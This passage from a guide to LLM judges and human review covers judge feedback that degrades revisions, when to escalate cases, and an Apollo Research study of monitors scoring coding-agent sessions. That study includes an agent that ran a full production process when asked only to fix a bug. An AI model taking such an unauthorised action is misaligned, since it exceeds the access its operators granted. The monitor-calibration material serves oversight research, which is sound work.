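A judge's complaint can also go back to the assistant, which rewrites its reply. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, each revised their own responses once:

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
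| None (original responses) | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| The program's exact list of failures | 90% |

The uninformed judge's complaints led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed, about as many as the 98 they fixed when told only to revise. But the models also broke 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 when told only to revise. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331. The other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere in the response.

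On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met kept falling with each round, from 0.851 at the start to 0.731 after one round, 0.706 after two and 0.683 after three. Acting only on the judge's most severe complaint reduced the first-round loss but didn't remove it.

The main experiment is extreme because few builders would hide the whole task from a judge. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

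On factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the supporting facts, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, about the same as the 74% after a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic problems, the bare instruction reduced correct solutions the most, from 88% to 69%, so it isn't a safe default either.

Giving the judge the right material doesn't guarantee good feedback. On the 300-response subset, Gemini 2.5 Flash as the informed judge still complained about roughly half of the requirements the responses had met, and its feedback helped no more than the bare instruction. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, informed feedback improved results on all three tasks, by 6 to 16 points, and uninformed feedback made all three worse. Stronger assistants might reject more of the false complaints, but the study didn't test any.

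In the refund case, a complaint based on the Canadian clause could turn a correct refusal into a wrongful refund. The shop should send a reply back for revision only when a program has confirmed that the cited clause applies. It should allow only one revision and keep the original reply unless the new one passes the same check.

### When to hand over to a person

A review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the judge on that case. Let $p_J$ and $p_R$ be the chances that the judge and the reviewer are wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong verdict, and $c$ the cost of a review. The shop should hand over the case if:

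$$(p_J - p_R) \times L > c$$

If the judge is wrong on 40% of its least confident verdicts, a reviewer is wrong on 30% of the same cases, and a mistake costs €60, then a review saves €6 on average, so it is worth paying for only if it costs less than that.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a gap of about this size. They had an AI fact-checker rate 1,918 sentences, sampling up to 50 verdicts on each and using the share that agreed as its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Handing only those sentences to the human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They picked the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.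 Each sentence also had several raters, which multiplies the cost of a review.

Many monitors output a severity score instead of a confidence. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models that scored 2,904 recorded coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). In one session, an agent ran a full production process when its task was only to fix a bug. In another, it saved a website token that is public by design. Apollo Research used these sessions to illustrate how much judges differ:

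| Judge | Unauthorised production run | Public token saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a person reviewed every session that scored 7 or more, they would review both sessions with GPT-5.5 as the judge, only the first with GPT-5.4, and neither with the other three judges. So a threshold chosen for one judge can't be reused for another.

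Scores are more dependable for ranking sessions. Opus 4.8's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference ranking, so a team that can review 50 sessions a week could reasonably take the 50 highest-scoring ones. Averaging scores from different developers' judges improved both the ranking and the scores. Averaging repeated runs of one judge did little for most models' calibration, because it reduces random variation but not a consistent tendency to score high or low.

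The reference scores also came from language models, although these knew which fault the researchers had inserted. A high correlation therefore shows agreement with the models' scores, which could still be wrong. Apollo Research checked 100 of the reference scores by hand and agreed with 99. It doesn't recommend any threshold.

Severity is also different from doubt, since a refund judge misled by the Canadian clause might give a correct refusal a high severity score with complete confidence. In the formula above, severity helps estimate $L$, while the sufficiency label and the judge's confidence help estimate $p_J$. The shop should set its threshold using its own labelled cases, with realistic retrieved text in the prompt, and set it again whenever it changes the judge.

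### What to show the reviewer

Irrelevant text affects people too. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley found that irrelevant details made people rely less on relevant ones. In one experiment, social-work students judged how likely a man was to be a child abuser. Their judgements were less extreme when his description also included irrelevant details.

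Under Bayes' rule, an irrelevant detail should not change a reviewer's estimate, because the detail is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. One explanation for why such details still sway people is that they average the evidence. If a reviewer puts the chance of a breach at 90% based on a refund clause and at 50% based on an irrelevant car-park memo, averaging the two gives 70%.

Later studies found the effect in other settings. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger reported in 1989 that it was stronger in people who thought they would have to justify their judgements, which is a concern for professional reviewers. In 2017, Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found that drug advertisements seemed less alarming when they listed minor side effects alongside serious ones.

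The dilution effect may arise partly because people reasonably assume that others don't mention things without a reason. In a 1996 experiment by Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Boettger, the effect disappeared among people who had to justify their judgements once they knew that nobody had screened the information for relevance. These studies didn't involve reviewing AI verdicts. Dilution also differs from the harm done by the Canadian clause, which presents the reviewer with a rival answer instead of just weakening support for the right one.

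A reviewer should see the claim in dispute, the passage the judge cited and the judge's reason, not everything the search returned. In a refund case, the customer's country and the dates should appear beside the claim. The reviewer also needs a link to the full register, in case the judge cited the wrong clause.

Reviewers should see the judge's reason last. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only the search results and selected quotations, the raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because raters followed the AI when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether the order matters, but they cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The shop could have reviewers record a provisional verdict from the claim and the passage, then show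 them the judge's reason and let them change their verdict.

The best display may also change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than when they worked alone.
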